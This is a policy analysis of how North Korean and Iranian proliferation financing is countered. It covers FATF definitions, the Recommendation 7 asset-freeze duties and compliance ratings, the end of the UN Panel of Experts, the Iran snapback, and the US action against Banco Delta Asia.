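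North Korea also does business in China, which hosts most of the workers, an estimated 20,000 to 70,000. The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a Seoul group, found that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered with the help of a shipping network through Russia and China, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). This evidence supports the FATF's claim that North Korea has more foreign business to pay for, but it is less useful for judging how many foreign banks take part. MRB Bank remains the best-documented case.

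### The end of the Panel of Experts

Until 2024, banks and governments could get such details from the UN. The Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to investigate breaches of the North Korea sanctions, and the Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the Panel's mandate. The mandate expired on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

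The Panel had begun to investigate North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and the MSMT accuses Russia of closing the Panel to escape scrutiny. The MSMT's members are Russia's opponents on this question, but the timing supports them, since the Panel's last report, dated 7 March, covered the shipments. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that Russia and China had long argued that the Council should ease the sanctions because of the humanitarian situation. That argument does not explain why nobody should report on breaches while the sanctions remain in force.

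The Panel gave banks facts they could check against a payment. Its final report, for example, described the movements of particular cargo ships, and a bank financing a shipment can look up the vessel. The Panel also supplied estimates that governments used to assess their own risks. The US Treasury's *2024 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* cites the Panel's finding that North Korea tried to steal as much as $2 billion between 2015 and 2019. Even the United States, which has its own intelligence agencies, relied on the Panel for a public figure, so a small finance ministry probably had few alternatives.

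The Panel closed just as the FATF began to demand more of countries, which must now assess proliferation risks to pass their evaluations. The FATF says that the end of the Panel "hampered" access to reliable information for these assessments. It responded with a report containing 40 case studies on evasion by people and firms linked to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed the report in June 2025, in the US Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards*, as an answer to private firms' demand for information they could act on. Banks can learn from the case studies how evasion works, but the details go out of date as soon as evaders change their companies and ships.

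### Eleven governments in place of a panel

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the MSMT in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work. It has published three reports, each on one subject:

- **May 2025:** military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.
- **October 2025:** cyber operations and IT workers. It put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at $1.65 billion or more in the first nine months of the year, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.
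- **September 2026:** labour abroad.

The MSMT's reports are comparable in detail to the Panel's. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website specialising in North Korea, rates the October 2025 report among the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activities. Before publishing the report on workers, the MSMT notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to reply.

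Its weakness is that readers often cannot tell where a claim comes from. Many findings in the first report rest on "an MSMT participating state", and the figures can differ widely. One participating state counted as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds shipped to Russia in 2024 alone. The Open Source Centre estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025, though it counted fewer types of ammunition. The estimate of workers abroad runs from 35,600 to 101,280, in at least 17 countries, which is too wide a range to be much use to an evaluator judging whether a country underestimates its risk. The Panel had reported more than 100,000 workers in about 40 countries, but the gap may reflect different methods rather than a decline.

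The MSMT also has no mandate from the Security Council. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to give it less authority than a UN body. Security Council Report suggests that the MSMT could admit more countries and explain its methods better. Pyongyang has made a cruder version of the objection, as Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. The missing mandate matters less within the FATF, because all eleven MSMT governments are members and can raise the findings there.

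Those governments have also imposed their own sanctions. In late October 2026, they and the EU issued a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and European measures over North Korea's cyber activities and workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Banks under those governments' jurisdiction must comply with the sanctions, but elsewhere the UN list still matters more.

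The Security Council's sanctions committee keeps that list. At the start of August 2026 it had no chair because Council members could not agree on the year's appointments. It still does routine work, and on 13 November it amended one entry, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The MSMT wants it to add people, firms and ships involved in evasion, but the committee decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition. Recommendation 7 does not require any country to freeze a company's assets just because the MSMT has named it as helping North Korea.

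## What counts as proliferation financing

The FATF has published a broad and a narrow definition of proliferation financing, but it grades countries only on the narrow one. It tied Recommendation 7 only to the Security Council's asset freezes, so a company can help North Korea without coming under that rule.

### From Resolution 1540 to Recommendation 7

Jonathan Brewer, in *Resolution 1540 (2004) and Proliferation Finance*, describes Resolution 1540 as the first in which the Security Council specifically addressed the financing of such weapons. Brewer once served as the financial expert on the UN's Iran panel. The Council acted after the exposure of the A. Q. Khan network, in which private dealers had supplied state weapons programmes. The resolution contains two financing clauses:

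- **Paragraph 2** obliges every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from financing such activities.
- **Paragraph 3(d)** obliges every state to control the funds and services behind exports and transshipments that would contribute to proliferation.

A non-state actor is a person or body that acts without the lawful authority of any state, so paragraph 2 does not apply to a government that funds its own nuclear weapons. Paragraph 3(d) does not specify whose proliferation it covers. Neither paragraph requires states to freeze assets or to create a separate crime of proliferation financing, and the resolution does not use that term. The Council first used it in a 2011 follow-up resolution and has never defined it.

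The FATF first tried to define proliferation financing in its *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008), which gave a working definition "for this report only". The definition covered financial services for the transfer and export of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their delivery systems and related materials, whether or not the bank knew what it was financing.

A project team rewrote the definition two years later in FATF's *Combating Proliferation Financing* (2010). The new version covered making and stockpiling weapons as well as trading in them. It also included dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, if the buyer wanted them for illegitimate purposes. To leave out legitimate trade, the team added the condition that the financing had to violate national law or, where applicable, an international obligation.

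The team called its definition provisional, and according to Brewer, the FATF has never formally approved it. Javier Serrat's *International Task Force Takes Aim at Illicit Proliferation Funding*, in WMD Junction, lists the twelve FATF members on the team, which did not include China or Russia. The team suggested many possible measures, including criminal penalties, wider customer checks and asset freezes.

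The full membership adopted little of this. In June 2011 the FATF told banks and other interested parties that it was discussing "whether and to what extent" to extend its rules on terrorist asset freezes to proliferation. When it adopted the revised Recommendations on 16 February 2012, it limited Recommendation 7 to asset freezes and left out the financing clauses of Resolution 1540. Countries must freeze the assets of people and entities the Security Council has designated over proliferation, those who act for them, and companies they own or control.

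### The duty to assess risk

For the next eight years the FATF required countries to assess their risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, but not of proliferation financing. In June 2019 the G20 governments, meeting in Fukuoka, called for further action. FATF (2020) consulted on a new duty the following year and said in advance that the draft would not cover "broader issues of counter proliferation".

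The FATF revised Recommendations 1 and 2 on 23 October 2020 (FATF 2020). Recommendation 1 now requires countries, banks and certain other businesses to identify and reduce their proliferation financing risks, and Recommendation 2 requires each country's authorities to coordinate better. The FATF postponed grading countries on the new duty until the current round of mutual evaluations.

FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) defines the risk that countries must assess as "strictly and only" a potential breach, non-implementation or evasion of the asset freezes in Recommendation 7. Breach and non-implementation happen when a listed person gets access to financial services because someone failed to apply the rules, such as a ministry that was slow to announce a designation or a bank that did not screen its customers properly. Evasion happens when a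 listed person deliberately gets around the freeze with shell companies, joint ventures or middlemen. A government may exempt a low-risk type of business from the assessment, but the business must still apply the freezes.

### The two definitions

The guidance puts the broad definition in a footnote and adds that countries need not assess that wider risk. The two compare as follows:

- **Broad.** Raising, moving or providing money or other assets for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their delivery systems or related materials, including dual-use goods bought for illegitimate purposes.
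- **Narrow.** A potential breach, non-implementation or evasion of the Security Council's proliferation-related asset freezes.

The broad definition of proliferation financing depends on what the money is for, and the narrow one on who benefits from it. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), a collection of case studies that followed the closure of the UN Panel of Experts, uses the broad definition for "proliferation financing" and the narrow one for "PF risk". In the FATF's vocabulary, "PF risk" therefore covers less than the full risk of proliferation financing.

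The footnote also drops the 2010 condition that the financing must be unlawful. Read literally, it covers a French bank that lends to the manufacturer of France's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Nobody at the FATF appears to want that result, but it might make a nuclear-armed member hesitate to turn the footnote into a rule.

### One purchase under both definitions

An invented case shows the difference. A trading firm in Kuala Lumpur orders a $300,000 machine tool from a Spanish manufacturer, supposedly to repair car parts, and pays from its account at a Malaysian bank. It then ships the tool to a missile factory in North Korea. The story is plausible because some machine tools can both repair cars and make missile components, as the FATF noted in 2008. Spain requires an export licence for this model, and the firm has lied to obtain one. Neither the firm nor the factory is on the UN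 list, and nobody on the list owns, controls or directs either of them.

The purchase fits the broad definition, since the money buys equipment for building a delivery system and the sale is illegal, but not the narrow one, because no listed person is involved. If a listed body ran the factory, the purchase would fit the narrow definition too, because Recommendation 7 also forbids providing assets to listed parties indirectly. In a real case, investigators might suspect such a link but be unable to prove it.

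| Change to the case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not caught | Caught |
| A listed entity owns the trading firm | Caught | Caught |
| The tool is on no export-control list | Not caught | Caught, though the 2010 wording requires some other breach of law |
| The firm's money comes from North Korean coal sales | Not caught, unless a listed party is behind the sales | Caught, and under the 2021 wording the coal sales may count too |

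Under the narrow definition, what a firm buys does not matter once a listed entity owns it. The Malaysian bank would have to freeze the firm's account even if the firm had ordered office chairs, which the broad definition would probably not cover. The narrow definition is therefore not a subset of the broad one.

The 2010 condition matters for unlisted goods. Sales to North Korea easily meet it because the Security Council restricts most trade with the country. But if the factory were in a country under no such sanctions, and the tool needed no licence, the sale might break no law. It would then fall under the 2021 wording but not the 2010 wording.

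The coal sales breach UN sanctions, but a bank that processes the payment falls outside the narrow definition because Recommendation 7 covers freezes on named parties, not bans on particular kinds of trade. The 2021 wording includes raising money, so it covers the sale if the proceeds are meant for weapons. The 2010 wording fits less well because the buyer is paying for coal. Under either version, investigators would struggle to follow the money once it entered the North Korean state budget.

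If the missile factory were in Iran and a listed Iranian entity owned the trading firm, the date of the tool purchase would determine whether it created any proliferation financing risk in the FATF's sense. The UN asset freezes over Iran's nuclear programme lapsed in October 2023, leaving only North Korea under the narrow definition, so the purchase would have created no such risk until the freezes returned on 27 September 2025. A month later, FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that Recommendation 7 applied to the freezes again and described the changes to the text as "minor reference updates".

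### The case for the narrow rule

A list makes clear what a bank must do. Bankers told the FATF before its 2010 report that they preferred lists, partly because they could freeze an account or refuse a payment "without the risk of legal challenge". A bank that turned away the Kuala Lumpur firm because it only suspected a link to missiles would be in a weaker position if the firm sued.

The broad concept has also been hard to apply in court. Only one member of the 2010 project team could report a successful prosecution for proliferation financing. The team blamed the difficulty of finding evidence, and noted that prosecutors found it easier to convict people of proliferation itself. Its members also disagreed about whether the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind states that have not signed them. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so whether a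 bank that finances Indian warheads is breaking an international obligation depends on which view one takes.

Banks also know little about the goods they pay for. In 2008 the FATF found that even suppliers often knew only the middleman, and that payment documents usually described goods in terms too vague or too technical for bank staff. Two years later it advised against using lists of sensitive goods to screen payments.

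British banks were still making the same complaint in March 2025, in a paper by their trade body, UK Finance (2025). According to a summary by the consultancy Comsure, *UK Finance Countering Proliferation Finance* (2025), most payments do not include enough detail to screen for dual-use goods. Banks cannot verify a customer's claim to hold an export licence, and the authorities do not tell banks which licence applications they have rejected. In the invented case, the Malaysian bank might see only a Spanish engineering company's name and an invoice number.

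A bank held responsible for activity it cannot detect may turn the business away. The FATF warned in 2010 that banks might refuse to serve a whole manufacturing sector or country, or demand a letter from the export-control authority before each transaction. Either response would hurt many honest exporters.

These are good reasons not to make bank clerks inspect machine tools, but governments can still define proliferation financing broadly. Customs officers and intelligence agencies can examine goods and buyers. A government could use the broad definition in its criminal law and risk assessment while asking banks only to screen names and follow up on specific warnings.

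The need for consensus is harder to overcome. Louis De Koker (2023), in *Towards meaningful action against proliferation financing*, writes that countries without nuclear weapons generally wanted the rules to cover all financing of weapons of mass destruction, while some nuclear-armed countries, including Security Council members, wanted to exclude their own programmes. *Proliferation Finance*, an explainer on a trade-compliance website, links the narrow approach to Russia and China's traditional caution about multilateral controls.

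Neither source cites a record of the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France have nuclear weapons too, so Russia and China may not have been the only members that preferred a narrow rule. But any one of these countries could have held up a broader rule. In 2023, De Koker saw little reason to expect members to agree on a wider scope. He thinks members might have cooperated more on chemical and biological weapons if the FATF had not grouped them with nuclear weapons.

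### The case against it

Darya Dolzikova and Emil Dall welcomed the new duty to assess risk soon after the FATF adopted it, but objected to its scope. In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, they argue that proliferators had adapted since 2012 by hiding behind front companies and misleading documents. The Security Council had responded by banning whole activities and most trade with North Korea, while the FATF still relied on its lists. An assessment on the FATF's terms would therefore miss much of what the Council prohibits.

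They also feared that a low requirement would discourage countries from doing more. The United States, Namibia, Gibraltar and Latvia had already assessed their proliferation financing risks without being required to, and some of these assessments covered more than the evasion of asset freezes. A limited national assessment would hurt small banks most, because they rarely have specialists who could do the work.

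The FATF's guidance leaves countries and businesses free to assess wider risks than the standards require. De Koker likewise points out that the standards are a minimum. But the FATF gives no credit for this wider work in its evaluations, so an overstretched finance ministry has little incentive to do it.

RUSI's *Crafting Robust Proliferation Financing National Risk Assessments* reviews 23 national assessments published between 2015 and 2023. Only 13 examined indirect threats such as front companies and intermediaries, and only 11 examined the country's financial and corporate infrastructure. Of the 16 that gave an overall rating, 11 rated the risk low or medium-low.

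Thailand, for example, concluded that its risk was medium to low and that it was not implicated in proliferation financing. Yet the UN Panel of Experts had linked several companies based there to North Korea. One was a front company associated with a shipping network that had helped arrange a concealed arms shipment from Cuba in 2013. According to RUSI, the Thai assessment appears to meet the FATF's standards despite this omission.

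That judgement may be too generous to Thailand. The narrow definition includes evasion, and evaders use front companies, so a careful assessor could fault the Thai report without a broader rule. Because the review includes assessments from before 2020, it also cannot show that the narrow definition caused the weaknesses. But it does suggest that a government can easily produce a shallow assessment and defend it as compliant.

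Relying only on the UN list is a serious problem because the list is short. It contains 80 individuals and 75 entities connected with North Korea, whereas the Panel's reports named 2,090 individuals and 2,306 companies. RUSI puts the listed share at less than 2 per cent, although its own figures give about 3.5 per cent. Some of the Panel's allegations may be wrong, but even if half were, a bank that checked only the list would still miss more than nine in ten of the individuals and companies correctly named.

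Brewer's main objection is that the FATF leaves out Resolution 1540. In a 2022 review, the Security Council's committee on the resolution found that around 58 per cent of UN members had measures relevant to financing exports and transshipments, not significantly more than in 2016. Brewer argues that peer review would help, because governments work hard to have laws in place before the FATF's assessors arrive. He wants the FATF to add the resolution's financing clauses to its standards, or at least publish guidance on them.

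De Koker's point about consensus counts against the first proposal. Guidance would be easier to agree on, but the FATF would not grade countries on it. Governments might also object that Resolution 1540 already binds them and that a FATF rule would add nothing. De Koker similarly believes that Recommendation 7 adds only limited value to existing sanctions. However, roughly four in ten countries lack the relevant export-finance measures, so assessors would have many gaps to correct.

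UK Finance complains, according to Comsure's summary, that international banks have to work with several definitions of proliferation financing at once, and that even agencies within one country may disagree. Banks cannot always tell which sanctions lists concern proliferation. An American list devoted to weapons of mass destruction clearly does, but governments put people on their Iran lists for many reasons. A bank may therefore be unable to tell its managers how many of its alerts were about proliferation.

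Britain's money laundering regulations add a third definition. According to the legal information service Lexis+, it covers providing funds or financial services for a wide range of weapons-related activities, but only when doing so breaches a relevant financial sanctions obligation. It might therefore apply to the Kuala Lumpur firm if Britain had put the firm on its own sanctions list, even though the UN had not.

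The banks' complaint supports one clear definition, but not necessarily a broad one. A broad definition that came with a duty to check goods would worsen the practical problems the same paper describes.

### A definition by 2030

In June 2025, the FATF report on evasion schemes proposed that the FATF consider adding an official definition of proliferation financing to its glossary within five years, by the middle of 2030. To inform that definition, the FATF should first consider reviewing all its members' risk assessments together within three years, by the middle of 2028.

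The report's reason was that differing definitions hinder detection, investigation and international cooperation. Some forms of legal assistance are available only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. A prosecutor who pursues the machine tool purchase under a broad law might not get that help from a country that punishes only breaches of the UN freezes. The report also showed how far practice had moved from the rule. Many governments submitted cases about Iran and Russia, although the narrow definition covered neither country at the time.

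The FATF has shown little public sign of progress since. It restored Iran to Recommendation 7 in October 2025 without revisiting the definition. It last updated the Recommendations in June 2026 (FATF 2012) but has not announced an agreed definition. The deadlines are still some way off, and the members whose disagreements produced the narrow rule would have to approve any new wording.

Even a broad definition in the glossary might change little. The 2025 report used a broad definition but stressed that it was not redefining the requirements of Recommendation 7. To hold countries responsible for purchases like the one in Kuala Lumpur, the FATF would also have to amend Recommendations 1 and 7, which currently limit countries' duties to the UN's asset freezes.

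## The duty to freeze assets without delay

Recommendation 7 applies to few people and companies, but its instructions to governments are detailed. Its interpretive note, reproduced in *Recommendation 7* by the FATF's Caribbean regional body (CFATF), covers the process from the Security Council's decision to the release of money for living costs.

### From the Security Council to the bank account

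The Council could list the Kuala Lumpur firm that bought a machine tool for a North Korean missile factory by naming it in an annex to a resolution, or it could leave the decision to its sanctions committee. The firm qualifies if it supports the weapons programme, or if it acts for or belongs to a listed party. Governments don't have to propose names, but FATF's *Guidance on Counter Proliferation Financing* (2018) notes that the Council depends on such proposals in practice. A government that proposes the firm should include enough detail to distinguish it from others with similar names.

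The listing binds Malaysia as a state, but the firm's bank must obey Malaysian law. The note therefore requires every government to have legal authority to freeze assets and an agency to enforce the freezes. Each government must also tell banks and certain other businesses, such as casinos, law firms and estate agents, about new names immediately and explain what they have to do. The duty to freeze applies to everyone in the country, including a landlord who holds the firm's deposit.

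The bank searches its records and freezes any money it holds for the firm, without warning the firm. The firm still owns the money but cannot withdraw, transfer or pledge it. The bank may add interest and payments due under contracts that predate the freeze, but it freezes those too. Nobody may give the firm new funds without a licence.

A bank must do more than compare names with the UN list, because the freeze also covers a listed party's agents and companies. If the director of a firm subject to the freeze runs its business through a cousin's account, the bank should freeze the firm's money there as well. The FATF calls this duty "rule-based" rather than risk-based, so a bank may not skip it because the customer is small or seems harmless. For North Korea, the UN Security Council has extended the freeze to ships. The freeze also covers the government's and ruling party's assets abroad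 if the country where they are located finds a link to the weapons programmes or other banned activities.

Next, the bank reports the frozen assets and any attempted payments to the authorities. A blocked payment can be more useful to an investigator than the account balance because it shows who the firm was trying to pay.

Banks also freeze the wrong people's money. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) lists both "Brigadier General Qasem Soleimani", who was a Revolutionary Guard commander, and "Ghasem Soleymani", who ran a uranium mine. Other Iranians share the name. Governments must publish a procedure for people whose money was frozen by mistake to prove who they are and get it back. People who are on the list can ask the UN to remove them.

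The Council's resolutions let a government release a listed person's frozen money for basic expenses such as food, rent, medicine and taxes. The government must first notify the sanctions committee, which has five working days to object. The Iran resolutions also allow a listed party to make payments under a contract signed before its listing if the contract has nothing to do with banned goods or services, no listed party receives the money, and the government gives the committee ten working days' notice.

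### What "without delay" means

The FATF's glossary defines "without delay" as ideally within a matter of hours of the UN listing. It also says countries should interpret the phrase in light of the need to stop assets from disappearing. The word "ideally" allows some flexibility, and the definition sets no maximum time.

In some countries, the law refers to the UN list as it stands at any given time, so a new name takes legal effect as soon as the UN publishes it. In others, a minister, court or legislature must first adopt a legal instrument that repeats the name. The hypothetical timeline below shows what can happen under each system to a firm with $402,000 in the bank.

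| Time | UN names bind automatically | A minister must sign an order |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening | The UN publishes the name and the freeze takes effect | The UN publishes the name, which has no force in national law yet |
| Weekend | The director reads the news, and the bank updates its screening software | The director reads the news, and the foreign ministry is closed |
| Monday morning | The director orders a transfer of $400,000 abroad, and the bank blocks and reports it | The director orders the same transfer, and the bank carries it out |
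| Thursday of the next week | The full $402,000 is still in the account | The minister signs the order, and the bank freezes the remaining $2,000 |

On paper, the second country has complied with the Council's decision and can even report a freeze. Its bank could have refused the transfer on Monday, and many international banks do apply UN names before national law requires it. But a local bank that did so would break its contract with the customer and have no legal protection. Even under the first country's automatic law, the money would have left if the bank there had not updated its software until Tuesday, although that bank would have broken the law.

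The European Union was long slow to apply new UN freezes. Its members apply them mainly through EU regulations, which bind banks in every member state without further national legislation. But a new UN listing takes effect this way only after the EU's institutions add the name to an annex. In the last round of mutual evaluations, FATF assessors repeatedly criticised member states because this step could take days or weeks. Some governments responded with national laws to cover the gap. Malta, for example, made UN listings directly binding.

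The right to challenge a listing does not justify delaying a freeze long enough for the money to be moved, because a court can review the freeze afterwards and the note expects governments to act without prior notice. The argument for the slower method is that a separate EU act gives a court something to review. In 2008, for example, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's terrorism list, because he had had no proper chance to contest the evidence.

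### The ratings

*Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing* (Dall and Keatinge, 2021), written for RUSI, analyses the ratings of 118 jurisdictions. The FATF's 2025 report on evasion schemes gives figures for 194.

| | October 2021 (118 jurisdictions) | April 2025 (194 jurisdictions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation 7: compliant** | 13% | 13% |
| **Recommendation 7: largely compliant** | 37% | 41% |
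| **Recommendation 7: partially or non-compliant** | 50% | 46% |
| **Immediate Outcome 11: high or substantial** | 18% | 16% |

Slightly more than half of all jurisdictions now have adequate laws, but only about one in six applies them well. In 2021, half were rated low for effectiveness, the worst grade, and only the United Kingdom and the United States received the top grade. In 2025, 45 per cent of the FATF's own members had one of the top two grades, compared with only 10 per cent of the rest of the network.

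In the 2021 paper's data, 20 per cent of jurisdictions have an overall rating of non-compliant on Recommendation 7. The paper's summary describes this figure as the share that did not comply with the requirement to freeze assets "without delay". The ratings do not measure how many countries are slow to freeze assets, because a country can be rated non-compliant for having no freezing law at all, while a country with a good law that takes effect three weeks late may get a better rating.

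Dall and Keatinge also compared each country's first rating on Recommendation 7 with its rating on Recommendation 6, which requires much the same freezing procedure for terrorists. A third of the countries did worse on proliferation, and only 6 per cent did better. A government that can freeze a terrorist's account within hours has most of the legal tools to do the same to a missile company, so a lower rating on proliferation suggests inattention more than inability. They also point out that governments have worked on terrorist financing for longer and know more about it.

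Countries did not learn much from each other's failures either. Those evaluated later in the round did no better than those evaluated earlier, even though they could read the published reports. But countries did respond to their own bad evaluations, and by October 2021, 31 jurisdictions had improved their rating on Recommendation 7 after receiving one. The number of non-compliant members fell from 14 to 6 in the Asia/Pacific Group and from 10 to 6 in the regional body for eastern and southern Africa. North Korea does business in both regions, so the new laws could be useful there.

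### Do good ratings mean more freezes?

The ratings are a better guide to a country's readiness to freeze assets than to what it has frozen. Assessors look at whether banks know their duties, whether supervisors check on them and whether the authorities have enough staff. These things help a country freeze assets, but neither the RUSI paper nor the FATF's figures include the amount of money any country has frozen.

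Even that amount would be hard to interpret. A country that has frozen nothing may have failed to look, or it may hold no North Korean money. A small island whose banks don't know about Recommendation 7 will probably get a low grade, but this makes little difference to North Korea if its agents do no business there. A large trading centre with a substantial grade may still hold most of their accounts. Agents who know they are listed also avoid opening accounts in their own names, so a good freezing system may find less money over time.

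Some evidence suggests that the grades matter. Dall and Keatinge write that many countries with these failings have proved highly vulnerable to abuse by North Korea. But they do not test whether countries with better grades suffer less abuse. North Korea may prefer poor countries with weak supervision of every kind, in which case a new freezing law alone would do little to keep it out.

The ratings can also be out of date. In the last round, a country that passed a new law could get a higher rating on Recommendation 7, but its effectiveness grade stayed the same until the next full evaluation. Of the 31 jurisdictions that improved their laws, 24 had started with low effectiveness, and nobody rechecked whether the new laws worked. A cycle took at least ten years, so a grade from 2015 could still stand in 2025.

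The new round of evaluations should fix part of this. According to FATF (2022), it runs on a six-year cycle, and follow-up focuses on specific actions rather than on legal texts alone. The evaluations also cover the newer duty to assess proliferation financing risks.

The Council of Europe notes that the revised rules also set out how assessors should treat supranational law. This matters for EU members, which share a single freezing procedure but receive separate grades. None of the changes requires a country to publish the hour at which a listing became binding or the sum its banks froze, the two figures that would show most directly whether a freeze came in time.

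### Iran's names leave the list and return

The UN freeze on Iran was unusual because it ended and then came back. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, lifted some of the sanctions and kept others for a limited time. In February 2018 the UN list still contained 23 people and 61 entities, according to the FATF. The freeze on them lapsed in October 2023, eight years after the deal's formal adoption. Britain and the EU kept those assets frozen under their own laws, but Recommendation 7 covers only UN freezes, so other countries could release the assets without breaking the FATF's standards.

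Resolution 2231 also contained the snapback procedure. Any country still taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution needed to stop the old ones from returning.

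Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Six resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the start of 28 September, as G7 (2025) recorded in a statement that promised "swift reintroduction" of the restrictions. The European response was quick, though not within hours:

- **29 September.** The EU reimposed its sanctions, including asset freezes, according to FIN-FSA's *Sanctions against Iran reimposed* (2025).
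- **1 October.** The UK government restored 121 UN listings. Two days earlier it had announced sanctions of its own on more than 70 Iranian people and organisations.
- **16 October.** The Finnish supervisor published its notice urging firms to take the prohibitions and freezes into account. EU law had bound them since the Council acted, so the notice was a reminder and did not start the freeze.

The 28th was a Sunday, which explains some of the EU's delay but not all of Britain's. The EU, Britain and the Iranians had all known the likely date for a month, and the names had been public since the Council and its sanctions committee listed them between 2006 and 2012. The interpretive note requires countries to freeze assets "without prior notice", but snapback gave every listed party 30 days' warning. Anyone whose assets were not already frozen under another law had ample time to move them.

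Britain's older freezes limited the damage because they already covered the names that had stayed on the UN list until 2023. The main gap was the names that the Security Council had removed earlier. The restored list has 37 more names than the February 2018 list. The additions include Bank Sepah, a state bank that came off the UN list in January 2016.

The restored list is also out of date. It includes Qasem Soleimani and the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who were both killed in 2020, and omits front companies that Iran has set up since 2012. But under the restored resolutions, the freeze also covers companies that listed parties own or control, including those of listed Revolutionary Guard figures and of Iran's state shipping line. The FATF had interpreted Resolution 2231 more narrowly, as leaving it to the Security Council to name such companies. A bank that screens only the 121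 names will therefore miss much of what it must now freeze.

### Two views of the law

Russia and China reject snapback. "We do not recognize snapback as coming into force," Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told reporters, according to NUFDI's *IranWatch Daily* (2025), a bulletin by a group opposed to the Iranian government. The two governments argue that the three European countries lost the right to use the mechanism by failing to keep their side of the deal and skipping its procedure for settling disputes.

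The Europeans have the better argument on the text. Resolution 2231 requires notice from a state taking part in the deal, but does not require that state to have a clean record. Most Council members rejected the United States' attempt to trigger snapback in 2020 because Washington had left the deal two years earlier, whereas Britain, France and Germany never left. The Russian and Chinese objection is stronger as a complaint about fairness, since Iran lost much of the deal's economic benefit after the American withdrawal and European governments did little to replace it.

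Whichever side is right about the UN freeze, a bank in Frankfurt has to freeze Bank Sepah's money, while a bank in Moscow answers to a government that says no such freeze exists. The disagreement could also weaken the freeze in countries that accept it. The exemptions for basic expenses and older contracts require notice to a sanctions committee, which the Security Council dissolved after the nuclear deal. If the committee were revived, Russia could block its decisions, as it can those of the committee on North Korea.

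The FATF treats the sanctions as back in force, and said in October 2025 that mutual evaluations would assess how countries apply them. In June 2026 it repeated its reminder about proliferation financing risks from Iran, in the statement circulated by Security Bureau (2026). It did so again that October, according to FIN-FSA's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026). A country should therefore be able to show assessors that it has restored the names to its sanctions list, told its banks and included Iran in its risk assessment.

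The first evaluations of the new round, of Belgium and Malaysia, came too early to test this properly. The FATF adopted both reports at its meeting of 22 to 24 October 2025 (FATF 2025), less than four weeks after snapback.

China will be harder to assess. It could have an excellent freezing law and still decline to apply it to the Iranian names. On the FATF's reading, assessors should then lower its grades for both Recommendation 7 and Immediate Outcome 11. China would reply that it has applied every UN listing that legally exists. As a FATF member, it would also take part in the plenary discussion of its own report.

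## Banks as enforcers

The UN's asset freezes cover a short list of names, but banks turn away far more business than the freezes require, and governments have learned to rely on this. A customs service can stop only goods that cross its own border, and a single veto can block the Security Council. But dollar payments usually pass through a bank in New York, so the United States can hurt a foreign bank outside its direct authority by giving orders to New York banks.

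Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, gave the US Treasury its main tool for using banks as enforcers. The Treasury can find that a foreign bank, country or type of account is of "primary money laundering concern" and then require American banks to take "special measures", from keeping extra records to closing the foreign bank's correspondent accounts. Glaser (2006), a Treasury official, told the Senate in *Testimony of Daniel Glaser* that the department had used this power against three countries and eight banks, and that each time financial markets abroad had taken protective steps of their own.

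### Banco Delta Asia

The best-known of the eight is Banco Delta Asia, a family-owned bank in Macau. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) describes it as the territory's fourth-smallest commercial bank, with about 340 employees and $35 million in equity. The bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for over 20 years. FinCEN accused senior staff of accepting large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars and agreeing to put them into circulation.

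The finding concerned counterfeiting, smuggling and drugs, and the link to weapons came out later. According to *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*, the bank acknowledged that it had served North Korea's Tanchon Commercial Bank, which Washington had blacklisted three months before the finding. It had also bought 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in three years for a commission of $1.50 an ounce, or only about $440,000 in total.

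Legally, the finding of September 2005 prohibited nothing. FinCEN only proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia, and it did not issue the final rule until March 2007. Depositors did not wait. They withdrew about $133 million, or 34 per cent of all deposits, within six days, according to the bank's lawyers, whom the International Herald Tribune's *Squeeze on Banco Delta Asia hit North Korea where it hurt* cited in early 2007. (South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table* puts the run at more than $130 million in a single day.)

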